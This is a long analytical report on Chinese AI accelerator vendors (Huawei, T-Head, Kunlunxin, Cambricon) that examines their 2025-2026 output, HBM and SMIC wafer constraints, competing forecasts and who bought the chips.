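Customers without Huawei's engineers may get much less. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices, using Huawei's standard software and an adapted version of vLLM. Getting both to work correctly required making twelve changes to the adapted vLLM's source code and switching off several speed optimizations that caused crashes or wrong results. In one of the two set-ups, output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell sharply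 at six. Yu notes that these are rough observations of unusually demanding models, and that later software may fix many of the faults.

TPP also doesn't measure memory capacity. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 1,342 GB at 16 bits each. A server with sixteen 810Es has 1,536 GB, which leaves 194 GB for the text of users' requests. At 8 bits, the same server has 865 GB left. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* recommend the 8-bit version because the 16-bit one limits how many requests the server can handle at once.

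Large jobs also depend on the links between chips, but IDC counts a 910C the same way whatever links it uses. In CloudMatrix, with 256 dies sharing the work, Zuo and colleagues measured 103 GB/s per die when collecting results from DeepSeek's experts, compared with 40 GB/s per GPU for H800s communicating between servers. When the dies sent data out to the experts, however, the rate fell from 71 GB/s with 8 dies to 54 GB/s with 256. A 910C outside such a system may have to use PCIe 4.0, an ordinary server connection that Blablová and Rahman put at 64 GB/s, compared with up to 900 GB/s for Nvidia's own links.

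Training is more demanding because thousands of cards have to work in step, and one failure can stop them all. If each card failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours, and the operator would lose the work done since the last saved copy each time. McGuire writes that Ascend chips are known to be substantially less reliable than Nvidia's, but gives no failure rate. On Yu's single server, faults inside the chips repeatedly stopped the service under sustained load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

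## How much each vendor could make

To finish an AI accelerator, a company needs working logic dies, HBM and a factory that can join them in a package. The scarcest of the three sets its output, however much it has of the other two. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, the calculation is:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2), (memory stacks ÷ 8) and (packages the factory can assemble)

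Packaging yield applies to all three because the dies and memory in a failed package usually can't be reused. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80% for Huawei, which means each working 910C uses up an average of 2.5 dies and ten memory stacks.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. That figure assumes no packaging losses. With losses of 20%, the memory would be enough for 1.3 million. With the same losses, the 2.9 million logic dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC would be enough for about 1.16 million, at two dies each. The memory and the dies were therefore enough for similar numbers of chips, but SMIC could make more dies, whereas China produced hardly any HBM.

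### Huawei's supplies in 2025

Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, to get around American export controls, according to Epoch AI. If that money paid for all 2.9 million dies, each die cost about $170.

If SemiAnalysis's mix of models is right, Huawei's 2024 and 2025 products used at most 2.8 million dies, including packaging losses, so the TSMC stock could have supplied nearly all of them. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues projected that it would make about 2.5 million in 2025.

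They also write that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock. That is hard to reconcile with 2.5 million dies from SMIC, enough for all of 2025, unless most of those dies arrived late in the year. This would fit their expectation that SMIC's production would reach a sufficient level only by the end of 2025. Either way, the supply of logic dies probably did not limit Huawei's output that year.

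Their statement that SMIC would need capacity for no more than 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month" can't be right as written. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would produce 1.6 million dies if every one worked. At the 26% yield in the earlier illustration, those wafers would produce about 420,000 working dies a month, or 5 million a year. They probably meant "millions per year".

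Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks of HBM. They estimate that 7 million of those came in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US government announced controls on HBM, and 31 December, when it began requiring full compliance. The rest of the 13 million came from other suppliers and routes.

Some foreign memory seems to have arrived after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied it attached to non-functional chips, and they believed this trade had stopped by September 2025. Epoch AI estimates the amount by counting any monthly revenue above the two companies' normal level as smuggling, and calls the result highly speculative.

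Even with these imports, memory supply limited production. Patel and colleagues projected that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend units in 2025, and calculated that it could have made 1.175 million with enough HBM. The shortage therefore reduced its output by about 370,000 units, almost half of what IDC says it shipped.

### The 2026 forecast that was too low

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary computer memory, which was only starting to make HBM. They thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Assuming no smuggling, they expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half.

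IDC counted 572,000 Huawei units in the first half of 2026, almost twice the forecast's maximum of 300,000 910Cs for the whole year. The forecast was also too low in computing power. Its maximum equals about 237,000 H100s, while Huawei's first-half shipments equal at least 289,000, even if every unit was the slower Ascend 950. In that case, the units' total memory bandwidth would have matched the full-year forecast.

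Some of these units could have come from 2025 production, since IDC counts shipments. But Epoch AI's estimate for the full year is 1.5 million, far too many for leftover finished stock to explain. It breaks down by source of memory:

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled before the controls |
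| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the total comes from the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. Epoch AI thinks its memory is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already made in large quantities. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and in a purported photograph its memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 750,000 figure is a Huawei plan reported by Tom's Hardware, not a count of chips made.

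Patel and colleagues had rejected LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. But Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, where slower memory matters less, and kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating text.

The other large difference is the stockpile, which Epoch AI thinks lasted into 2026. Its calculation runs as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
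- In late 2024 and 2025, it made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, for a total of 6.08 million stacks.
- With a packaging yield of 80%, those chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory for some of its 2025 chips, which saved an equal amount of the stockpile for 2026. The 280,000 is the difference between two large estimates, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and rises to 410,000 if Huawei received 90%. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect.

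The pessimism about Chinese HBM, however, seems to have been justified. Epoch AI expects domestic HBM to supply 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total, while the low end of the 2025 forecast implied 32 million GB. Even Epoch's figure may be too high. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM that it calls its own, but it had not named the manufacturer.

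If Huawei made none of the 950DTs in the table, its 2026 total would be 1.18 million. DIGITIMES forecasts 2.123 million high-end Chinese accelerators and expects Huawei to supply over half of them, or more than 1.06 million. Either number would be well above Huawei's 2025 total.

In 2025, Bloomberg reported a more modest Huawei plan, citing unnamed people familiar with it. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend products. If all of Huawei's first-half units had two dies, it had already shipped 1.14 million dies by June.

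The same report describes 600,000 as roughly double the 2025 output, which implies that Huawei made about 300,000 910Cs that year, less than half of SemiAnalysis's projection. If that is right and the rest of IDC's 812,000 units were 910Bs, Huawei shipped about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 instead of 570,000. But a plan reported before the end of the year is weak evidence of what Huawei shipped.

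Huawei still can't make enough chips to meet demand, as it admitted in September 2026, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). That month, two unnamed sources told Reuters that the 950DT's price had risen to over 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays the report and attributes the rise to the cost of HBM. The new price is almost twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

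### T-Head

T-Head's chip uses a Chinese 7-nanometre process, according to a report cited by TrendForce. "7-nanometre" refers to a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. The foundry is most likely SMIC, although the report's passage on the process doesn't name it, because SMIC is the leading Chinese foundry and makes Huawei's chips with the same class of process. There is no reliable public figure for T-Head's yield.

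The supplier of the Zhenwu 810E's memory is also unconfirmed. The chip uses HBM2e, and Epoch AI says most of the stockpiled Samsung memory was HBM2e, so T-Head probably used some of those imports. If each chip's 96 GB comes in six stacks of 16 GB, the 470,000 chips that Alibaba had delivered by February 2026 contained 2.8 million stacks. Epoch puts Huawei's share at 80%, which leaves only 2.6 million stacks for all other Chinese companies, before any packaging losses.

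T-Head may have bought memory before the purchases counted in that estimate, or some of its chips may have had less than 96 GB. If neither is true, Huawei received less than 80% of the stockpile and had enough memory left for fewer than 280,000 910Cs in 2026.

Alibaba has announced an expansion without saying how many chips it will make. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects production capacity for high-quality AI chips to grow through 2026 and 2027, TrendForce reported. Alibaba Cloud raised the price of renting 810Es by between 5% and 34% from 18 April 2026, citing demand and supply costs.

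Alibaba also increased T-Head's capital in June, for the first time in over three years, according to *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026). The money can pay for designs, memory and advance orders, but it does not give T-Head a foundry of its own.

Any large increase probably depends on newer products. In August, Wu expected T-Head's second-generation chip to go into production in the second half of 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production*, 2026). T-Head had not yet sent the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. A month later, T-Head unveiled the Zhenwu V900 and scheduled mass production for the first quarter of 2027 (Zhang, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, 2026). The V900 is probably the second-generation chip Wu described, and if so, it will add little to T-Head's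 2026 output.

### Kunlunxin

Kunlunxin has used foreign manufacturers for each generation of its chips, though it is less clear who made the logic die in the P800, its main 2025 product. The first generation used Samsung's packaging and HBM on an interposer. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis* found a TSMC die in the second, mounted on an ordinary substrate instead of an interposer. With the P800, Kunlunxin went back to an interposer and split the packaging between Samsung and a Chinese company.

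Samsung may also have made the P800's die. Chen and Wang describe a long-running foundry partnership between Samsung and Baidu in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions*. The Chinese packages show that Samsung did not do the final assembly of at least some P800s, but a packaging company can work with another foundry's dies. The P800's yield and memory supplier are also unconfirmed.

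If Samsung did make the dies, Kunlunxin's 116,000 cards in 2025 used none of SMIC's capacity, and Kunlunxin's main risk was losing a foreign supplier for political reasons. Kunlunxin could switch to the Chinese package without redesigning its servers, but TechInsights found differences between the two versions' interposers and other parts. A second packaging company also wouldn't help if the foundry stopped supplying dies.

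Baidu's published five-year chip plan doesn't name a manufacturer, which is why Chen and Wang question Samsung's future role. According to TrendForce, the plan includes the M100 in 2026 and the M300 in 2027, but these are launch dates, not production targets. Ticong (2025) reported in *Baidu's Kunlunxin Chips Power China's AI Hardware Push* that analysts expect rapid expansion. That expectation can't be turned into a useful forecast without a number of chips, a foundry or a memory supplier.

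### Cambricon

Cambricon depends on SMIC, which makes its Siyuan chips using the N+2 process, a version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for this process could sharply limit Cambricon's growth. It was responding to a Bloomberg report that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690.

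Bloomberg's article also put the yield of both chips at 20%, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. That is low but believable, because in the simple yield model a die as large as the 910C's would yield 20% at 0.24 defects per square centimetre, only slightly more than the illustrative 0.2.

Cambricon could also increase production without more wafers by improving its low yield. Raising the yield from 20% to 30% would give it 50% more working dies.

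The 500,000-chip target and the yield come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, not from Cambricon. The 2025 figure used for comparison, 142,000 chips, was a Goldman Sachs estimate, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon later reported producing 127,673 chips, so the estimate was about 11% too high, and reaching the target would mean almost quadrupling production.

Cambricon now looks very unlikely to make 500,000 cards in 2026. IDC's figures put its shipments at no more than about 100,000 cards in the first half of the year, so it would have to ship at least 400,000 in the second half to reach that total. It could be making more cards than it ships and building up stock, but hardly enough to make up the difference.

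Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* that HBM could also limit Cambricon's production, although the company's memory supplier is unconfirmed. Two sources told Reuters in September 2026 that the indicated price of Cambricon's next chip, the 690, had risen by 20% to 30% in two months, according to China Economic Review. Huawei's next chip became more expensive at the same time. Memory costs were pushing prices up, which a shortage of SMIC wafers alone would not explain.

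### Competition for SMIC's wafers

Huawei, Cambricon and probably T-Head all need SMIC's most advanced production lines, as do companies that design phone processors. Patel and colleagues put the total capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

By that estimate, the AI companies need only a small part of the capacity. If each of Cambricon's 300,000 planned 590s and 690s had one die as large as the 910C's, then at a yield of 20% Cambricon would need about 1,600 wafers a month, less than 3% of SMIC's capacity for 2026. The share would double if each chip had two dies.

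Huawei's demand is larger, but its newest chip, the Ascend 950, uses smaller dies, so each wafer yields more of them. At the illustrative defect rate, a wafer produces about 64 working 950 dies, compared with about 21 for the 910C. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take around 3,500 wafers a month, or 6% of capacity, allowing for packaging losses.

TrendForce's expectation of a serious shortage is therefore puzzling. SMIC may have less capacity than estimated or worse yields, or it may not want to give the AI companies more of its capacity. Patel and colleagues explain that a small phone processor has a much better yield than an Ascend die and made more business sense for SMIC. A company in Cambricon's position can then run short of wafers even if SMIC has plenty in total.

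Two changes could ease the competition. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 on a newer process, N+3, which would free N+2 capacity for Cambricon if the two processes don't need the same machines. Huawei is also building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They expect this to leave more of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon and others. That forecast dates from 2025, and Epoch AI still treats SMIC as Huawei's manufacturer in 2026.

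More wafers would not help much without more memory. As stocks of foreign HBM run out, Huawei's rivals will also compete with it for HBM from CXMT. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's supply in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. It names the competitors as Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and the GPU company Biren.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese production to increase sharply in 2027, with shipments of 4.8 million AI chips, according to 东方财富网. It attributes the increase to more advanced foundry capacity and better domestic HBM supply. Chinese companies would meet 68% of China's demand in 2027, up from 45% in 2026, and 95% by 2030.

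Epoch AI is more cautious, estimating that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's worldwide output. Its estimate for 2026 is 880,000, but most of that depends on stockpiled HBM, smuggled HBM or the slower memory in the 950PR. In this scenario, Chinese HBM takes two years to replace those sources.

Morgan Stanley's forecast counts chips from all Chinese vendors, while Epoch AI's covers only Huawei and mostly measures computing power. The two can be compared by calculating how many chips the Chinese HBM in Epoch's model would supply.

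Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If wafer starts rise steadily within each year, they average 7,000 to 9,000 a month over that period, well below the 30,000 estimated for the end of 2026. For accelerators finished in 2027, the average is about 32,000 a month, or 3.5 to 4.5 times as many.

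Epoch also assigns Huawei all of XMC's output, which is a tenth the size of CXMT's, so the 240,000 950DTs in the 2026 estimate would use about 77% of Chinese HBM. If yields and memory per chip stay the same, all Chinese HBM would be enough for about 310,000 such chips in 2026 and 1.1 to 1.4 million in 2027.

Morgan Stanley's 4.8 million is more than three times that. It could be right if most of the chips use other kinds of memory, as the 950PR and many inexpensive inference cards do, or if China keeps getting large amounts of foreign HBM. Otherwise, Chinese HBM production would have to grow much faster than in Epoch's model. CXMT may soon have more money to expand, since it was preparing a share offering that Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) thought would probably be China's largest in semiconductors (*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*).

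The 2025 forecast failed because Huawei found ways around the HBM shortage, and Epoch AI's 1% scenario deliberately excludes such workarounds. The scenario is better read as an estimate of what Chinese HBM can support than as a prediction of Huawei's total output. But Huawei may not use slower memory again, as it did in the 950PR, because Epoch AI sees no sign of it in Huawei's published plans through 2029. More units with slow memory would also add less to China's ability to run large models than a reader might expect from the 4.8 million figure.

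Analysts' estimates for 2025 differ. Morgan Stanley puts Chinese self-sufficiency at 35%, while TrendForce gives Chinese suppliers 66% of the country's AI server market that year and 79% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). These shares may measure different things, so calculating a rise from one firm's 2025 figure to another's 2027 figure would be meaningless.

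The table gives IDC's units for 2025 and the best available evidence for the rest. Italics mark inferences.

| Vendor | Units, 2025 | Foundry for 2025 chips | Memory source | Main limit | Latest output forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | TSMC (stockpiled dies) and SMIC | Mostly stockpiled Samsung HBM, some from SK Hynix | HBM | 1.5 million in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate |
| T-Head | 265,000 | *SMIC* | *Stockpiled Korean HBM* | *HBM and SMIC's capacity* | No number; Alibaba expects capacity to grow through 2027 |
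| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | *Samsung* | Unconfirmed | *Access to a foundry* | No number; new chips planned for 2026 and 2027 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | SMIC, according to press reports | Unconfirmed | Yield, its share of SMIC's capacity and HBM | 500,000 in 2026, from Bloomberg's sources; *now very unlikely* |

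## Who bought and used the chips

If T-Head supplies 1,000 cards, a carmaker could buy them for its own data centre, Alibaba's cloud business could install them and rent them to the same carmaker, or Alibaba could use them for its own language models and shopping recommendations. A tracker could count 1,000 shipments in each case. IDC's rule for in-house cards is unknown, so the 1.65 million figure may include all three uses.

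Card sales, rentals and Alibaba's internal use are very different as evidence of demand. A carmaker that buys cards has chosen them over a competitor's and loses money if they perform poorly. If it rents them, it can leave when the contract ends, and the risk stays with Alibaba, which had to order the cards before it knew how many it could rent out. When Alibaba runs its own models on them, no outsider has judged the chip. Alibaba may still have good reasons to prefer its own chip, such as keeping the supplier's profit within the group, but another company wouldn't buy it for those reasons.

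Cloud companies also sell access to their own models and charge outside customers by the token. The cloud company picks the chip that runs the model, and the customer may never learn which one it was.

### T-Head

Alibaba (2026) announced in May that more than 60% of T-Head's computing capacity "now serves external customers". A Caixin Global (2026) timeline applies the same share to the 470,000 chips that T-Head had shipped by February. Most of the evidence suggests that these customers mostly rent computing capacity rather than buy T-Head's cards.

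Ma describes clusters of 10,000 chips inside Alibaba Cloud that serve more than 400 clients. The clients include State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the electric carmaker XPeng and the social media company Sina Weibo. According to TrendForce, Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 price rise applied to Zhenwu "compute services", meaning the use of the chips. *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026), a Chinese business column, also describes T-Head as reaching outside users mainly through Alibaba Cloud.

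T-Head's main direct customer is therefore its parent, Alibaba. Much of its annualised revenue of over 10 billion yuan probably comes from other parts of the group, at prices the group sets, so the revenue of about 37,000 yuan per card calculated earlier may not be what an outside buyer would pay.

The 60% is also hard to match with Alibaba's other numbers. Sixty percent of 470,000 chips is 282,000, but the May announcement puts only "over 100,000" on Alibaba's public cloud, which is open to any customer. If the public cloud total is close to 100,000, about 180,000 chips served outsiders in some other way. Alibaba may have set aside whole clusters for large clients or installed chips in the clients' own buildings. It may also count chips that run its Qwen models for paying customers. That business was growing quickly, and the customer base of Model Studio, Alibaba's service for using AI models,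 grew eightfold in a year. Or the 60% may refer to computing capacity, as Alibaba's wording suggests, rather than the number of chips.

This affects how strong the 60% is as evidence of outside interest in the chip. A company that pays for answers from Qwen hasn't chosen T-Head's hardware, while one that rents the chips to run its own programs has at least accepted it and may have had to adapt its software. The best evidence is therefore probably the public cloud, where Alibaba counts more than 30 carmakers and self-driving companies as users.

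If 60% of IDC's 265,000 cards for 2025 went to outside users, they would have received 159,000 and Alibaba 106,000. But Alibaba's word "now" suggests that the outside share used to be lower, so Alibaba may have used more than 106,000 of the 2025 cards for its own work. That work includes shopping recommendations and customer service, according to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global article.

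T-Head's planned stock market listing may provide better figures, since a public prospectus would normally show how much of the company's revenue comes from Alibaba. Alibaba, which owns all of T-Head, disclosed in November 2026 that the unit had filed confidentially in Hong Kong on 11 September, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026).

### Kunlunxin

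The published figures for Kunlunxin split its revenue between Baidu and outside customers. 降噪NoNoise cites investment bank data that put outside customers at about 40% of 2025 revenue. Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* also gives about 40%, while The Next Web (2026) gives over 50%.

The higher figure seems to have started as a forecast. Before the end of 2025, sources told Reuters they expected outside sales to exceed half of that year's revenue, according to 虎嗅网, whose article also gives the 40% figure. The 40% figure is safer because a January 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu's AI chip arm Kunlunxin files confidentially for Hong Kong listing*, still described Kunlunxin as mainly supplying Baidu. Kunlunxin's listing documents could settle the question, but they were still confidential on 3 November 2026, when Baidu denied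 rumours of a delay (可, 2026, *昆仑芯IPO推迟？*).

If Baidu and outside customers paid the same price per card, outside customers' 40% share of revenue would mean they received about 46,000 of the 116,000 cards IDC counted. If Baidu paid a quarter less per card, outside customers would have received about 39,000, or a third.

Kunlunxin's 40% external share is based on who buys its chips, while T-Head's 60% is based on who uses them. When Baidu buys a card and rents it to a bank, Kunlunxin's revenue comes from Baidu, so the card counts as in-house. Alibaba would describe a T-Head card rented out the same way as serving an external customer. By Kunlunxin's measure, T-Head's external share could be close to zero. There is therefore better evidence that other companies buy Kunlunxin's chips, even though its percentage is lower.

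Baidu itself uses many of the chips. It announced in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800s, equal to 26% of IDC's count for the year, though some of those chips may have shipped in 2024. An important version of ERNIE 5.1, Baidu's language model, was later trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to 钛媒体's *百度港股涨超8%，昆仑芯估值瞄准500亿美元*. 降噪NoNoise points out that Baidu's orders let Kunlunxin reach volume production with less testing by outside customers, but also left investors wondering whether it could manage without its parent.

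In November 2025, Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, listed China Merchants Bank, the grid operator China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo as outside customers. 张 and 刘 (2025), in *百度集团-SW（09888.HK）深度报告*, a report for the broker Guosen Securities, added the telecom operator China Mobile and the carmaker BYD, and expected substantial orders from local-government computing projects. Neither source gives the number of cards each customer bought.

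Tencent has since become a customer too, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was considering becoming one, according to unnamed sources of the technology publication The Information. 杨 (2026) relayed their account in *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO*.

Kunlunxin's share sale may make its future orders harder to interpret. The Information reported that the company has asked some investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned investment, although Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Straits Times, *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO*, 2026). At seven times, an investor who wanted 10 million yuan of shares would be asked to buy 70 million yuan of chips, or roughly 1,600 to 2,300 cards at Kunlunxin's implied 2025 prices. Some of those buyers might want the shares more than the chips. A chip investor told 降噪NoNoise that the request came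 up in talks with investors but wasn't binding and had no deadline. The request can't have affected the 2025 count.

### Cambricon

Cambricon has no parent company with a cloud business, so it sold all of its roughly 116,000 cards to outside customers. That is about two and a half times as many as Kunlunxin probably sold outside Baidu. It may also be more than T-Head sold to other companies, although T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards in total.

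A large part of those sales probably went to ByteDance. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Cambricon's chip was popular among Chinese companies, "especially ByteDance". 降噪NoNoise also lists ByteDance as a major customer, but warns that its work on its own chip could disrupt Cambricon's shipments. *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了*, by the business column 超聚焦 (2026), describes ByteDance as supporting Cambricon mainly to get a better price and a chip suited to its needs. These accounts agree, but they may draw on the same industry talk, and none includes the number of cards ByteDance bought.

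A jump in Cambricon's contract liabilities is another hint that it depends on large orders. These liabilities, mostly customers' payments for goods they haven't yet received, rose from 1 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 396 million three months later, according to 降噪NoNoise. At Cambricon's average 2025 revenue per card, that would pay for about 7,200 cards. One or two large customers could easily cause such a jump, but so could many smaller ones paying in advance because chips were scarce.

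ByteDance has alternatives to Cambricon. It was in talks to buy inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX and was testing Kunlunxin's processors, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. It also reportedly planned to buy from Huawei in 2026. If ByteDance changed its plans, several vendors' shipments could change in the same year, and a table of vendors would not show that one customer was responsible.

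### Huawei

Less is known about Huawei's buyers than about the other three vendors' buyers. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish Ascend sales by customer. Ma reports that telecom operators and technology companies use Ascend chips in large clusters, but doesn't name the companies or give the clusters' sizes.

Even a large cluster of 10,000 cards would account for only 1.2% of the 812,000 Huawei cards IDC counted. Research projects such as *KunPeng* show how people use the chips, but they don't show where most of them went.

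Local governments' computing centres, many of them under implicit instructions to buy Chinese, are the most likely large group of buyers. If their purchases of Chinese chips matched the overall market, half of those chips came from Huawei. Huawei's share may have been larger, because its 910C was more powerful than any other Chinese card in volume production. This is an inference from market figures, not a count of contracts.

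Huawei also rents out Ascend computing power through its own cloud business, much as Alibaba does with T-Head's chips. Nobody has published how many cards that business uses.

Internet companies seem to have become more important customers in 2026. Capacity, a trade publication on data centres and networks, reports planned orders from ByteDance and Alibaba but treats them as unconfirmed. An order from Alibaba would suggest that its subsidiary T-Head can't meet all of its needs, or that Huawei's new chip is better for some of them. DeepSeek is also doing more with Ascend. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek still produced most of its tokens on Western hardware. A year later, it released open-source software for running AI models on Ascend, according to 东方财富网.

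In-house use can be estimated for T-Head and Kunlunxin. If Alibaba took all of T-Head's 265,000 cards and Baidu took 50% to 60% of Kunlunxin's, in-house use was 323,000 to 335,000 cards, or about a fifth of all Chinese cards shipped in 2025. If Huawei's cloud also took a fifth of Huawei's cards, the in-house share would rise to about 30%. Huawei's one-fifth is only an illustration, but Huawei shipped so many cards that its own use affects the result more than the exact split at Kunlunxin.

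### Policy and choice

Beijing pushed companies as well as government agencies to adopt Chinese chips, Khaleej Times reported. American export controls also left companies with fewer chips to choose from, even if they ignored Beijing.

Nobody has published how many cards the local centres bought, so the 1.65 million can't be divided into cards bought because of policy and cards bought by choice. The lists of known customers don't make that division possible either. State Grid, China Southern Power Grid, China Mobile and the Chinese Academy of Sciences all belong to the state, which can tell them what to buy. XPeng, Geely, BYD, vivo and Sina Weibo are private companies with more freedom, though they too had limited access to Nvidia's products.

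At least some of the biggest private buyers still wanted Nvidia chips and would probably have bought fewer Chinese cards in an open market. In January 2026, according to Ma, Reuters and other outlets reported that Chinese regulators had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by several companies, including DeepSeek and ByteDance. Ma also quotes Omdia analyst He Hui, who described internet companies as trying to buy Nvidia's advanced chips within the rules while supporting Chinese chips as far as possible.

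Baidu explained demand similarly. In August 2026, it told investors that Kunlunxin had good prospects because local buyers would have no alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026). A company trying to sell shares in its chip unit would have strong reason to credit the chips themselves instead, so Baidu's statement is fairly strong evidence that the lack of foreign chips mattered.

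The H200's later sales are less informative. 东方财富网 reports that Nvidia had delivered some of the chips to Chinese customers by October 2026, but that they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Sales could have been this low because Beijing was holding buyers back or because buyers had lost interest.

Buyers had more freedom in choosing between Chinese vendors. ByteDance could compare Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Iluvatar and Huawei on price, speed and the work needed to adapt its software. A shortage of computing power also encouraged buyers to experiment. According to 东方财富网, managers at Biren said in May 2026 that cloud companies were keen to test new Chinese GPUs because they couldn't meet demand for tokens. Biren sells such GPUs, so it has an interest in saying this, but the explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on government instructions.

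Company executives in a survey that TrendForce cites from Bloomberg said Chinese products made up 30% of their current AI accelerator budgets, and they expected that share to be 46% over the next 12 months. If their budgets stayed the same, spending on Chinese accelerators would rise by 53% and spending on foreign ones would fall by 23%. If budgets grew by 30%, spending on foreign accelerators would stay about the same and all of the growth would go to Chinese suppliers. Budgets may well have been growing, since 80% of the executives said their total infrastructure spending was over budget that year, largely because of AI.

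The 30% is lower than Chinese vendors' 41% share of cards in 2025. Chinese cards may have been cheaper on average, so the same number took up less of the budget. Company executives also wouldn't represent government computing centres, which probably bought a higher proportion of Chinese chips. The survey measures expectations. TrendForce's account also doesn't separate executives who preferred Chinese chips from those who expected to have no choice.

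The brokerage Bernstein expected a much faster change, according to TrendForce, with Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falling from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026 and Huawei's passing 50%. Nvidia's share of units can't fall that far if IDC is right, because the 678,000 cards Nvidia shipped in the first half are already 14% of the 4.77 million that IDC's forecast implies for the whole year. Bernstein may have been measuring share by revenue or counting only more advanced chips.

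Policy is likely to create more demand from 2026. China plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan in data centres over five years, with at least 80% of core technologies, including chips, coming from Chinese suppliers, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the same TrendForce article. That averages about 400 billion yuan a year, more than the 334 billion that the consultancy 灼识咨询 estimated for all data-centre AI products in China in 2025, though that sum must also cover buildings and power. In September 2026, the industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards or more and for more work to make systems compatible with Chinese chips, 东方财富网 reported. One 100,000-card cluster would need almost as many cards as Cambricon shipped in 2025.

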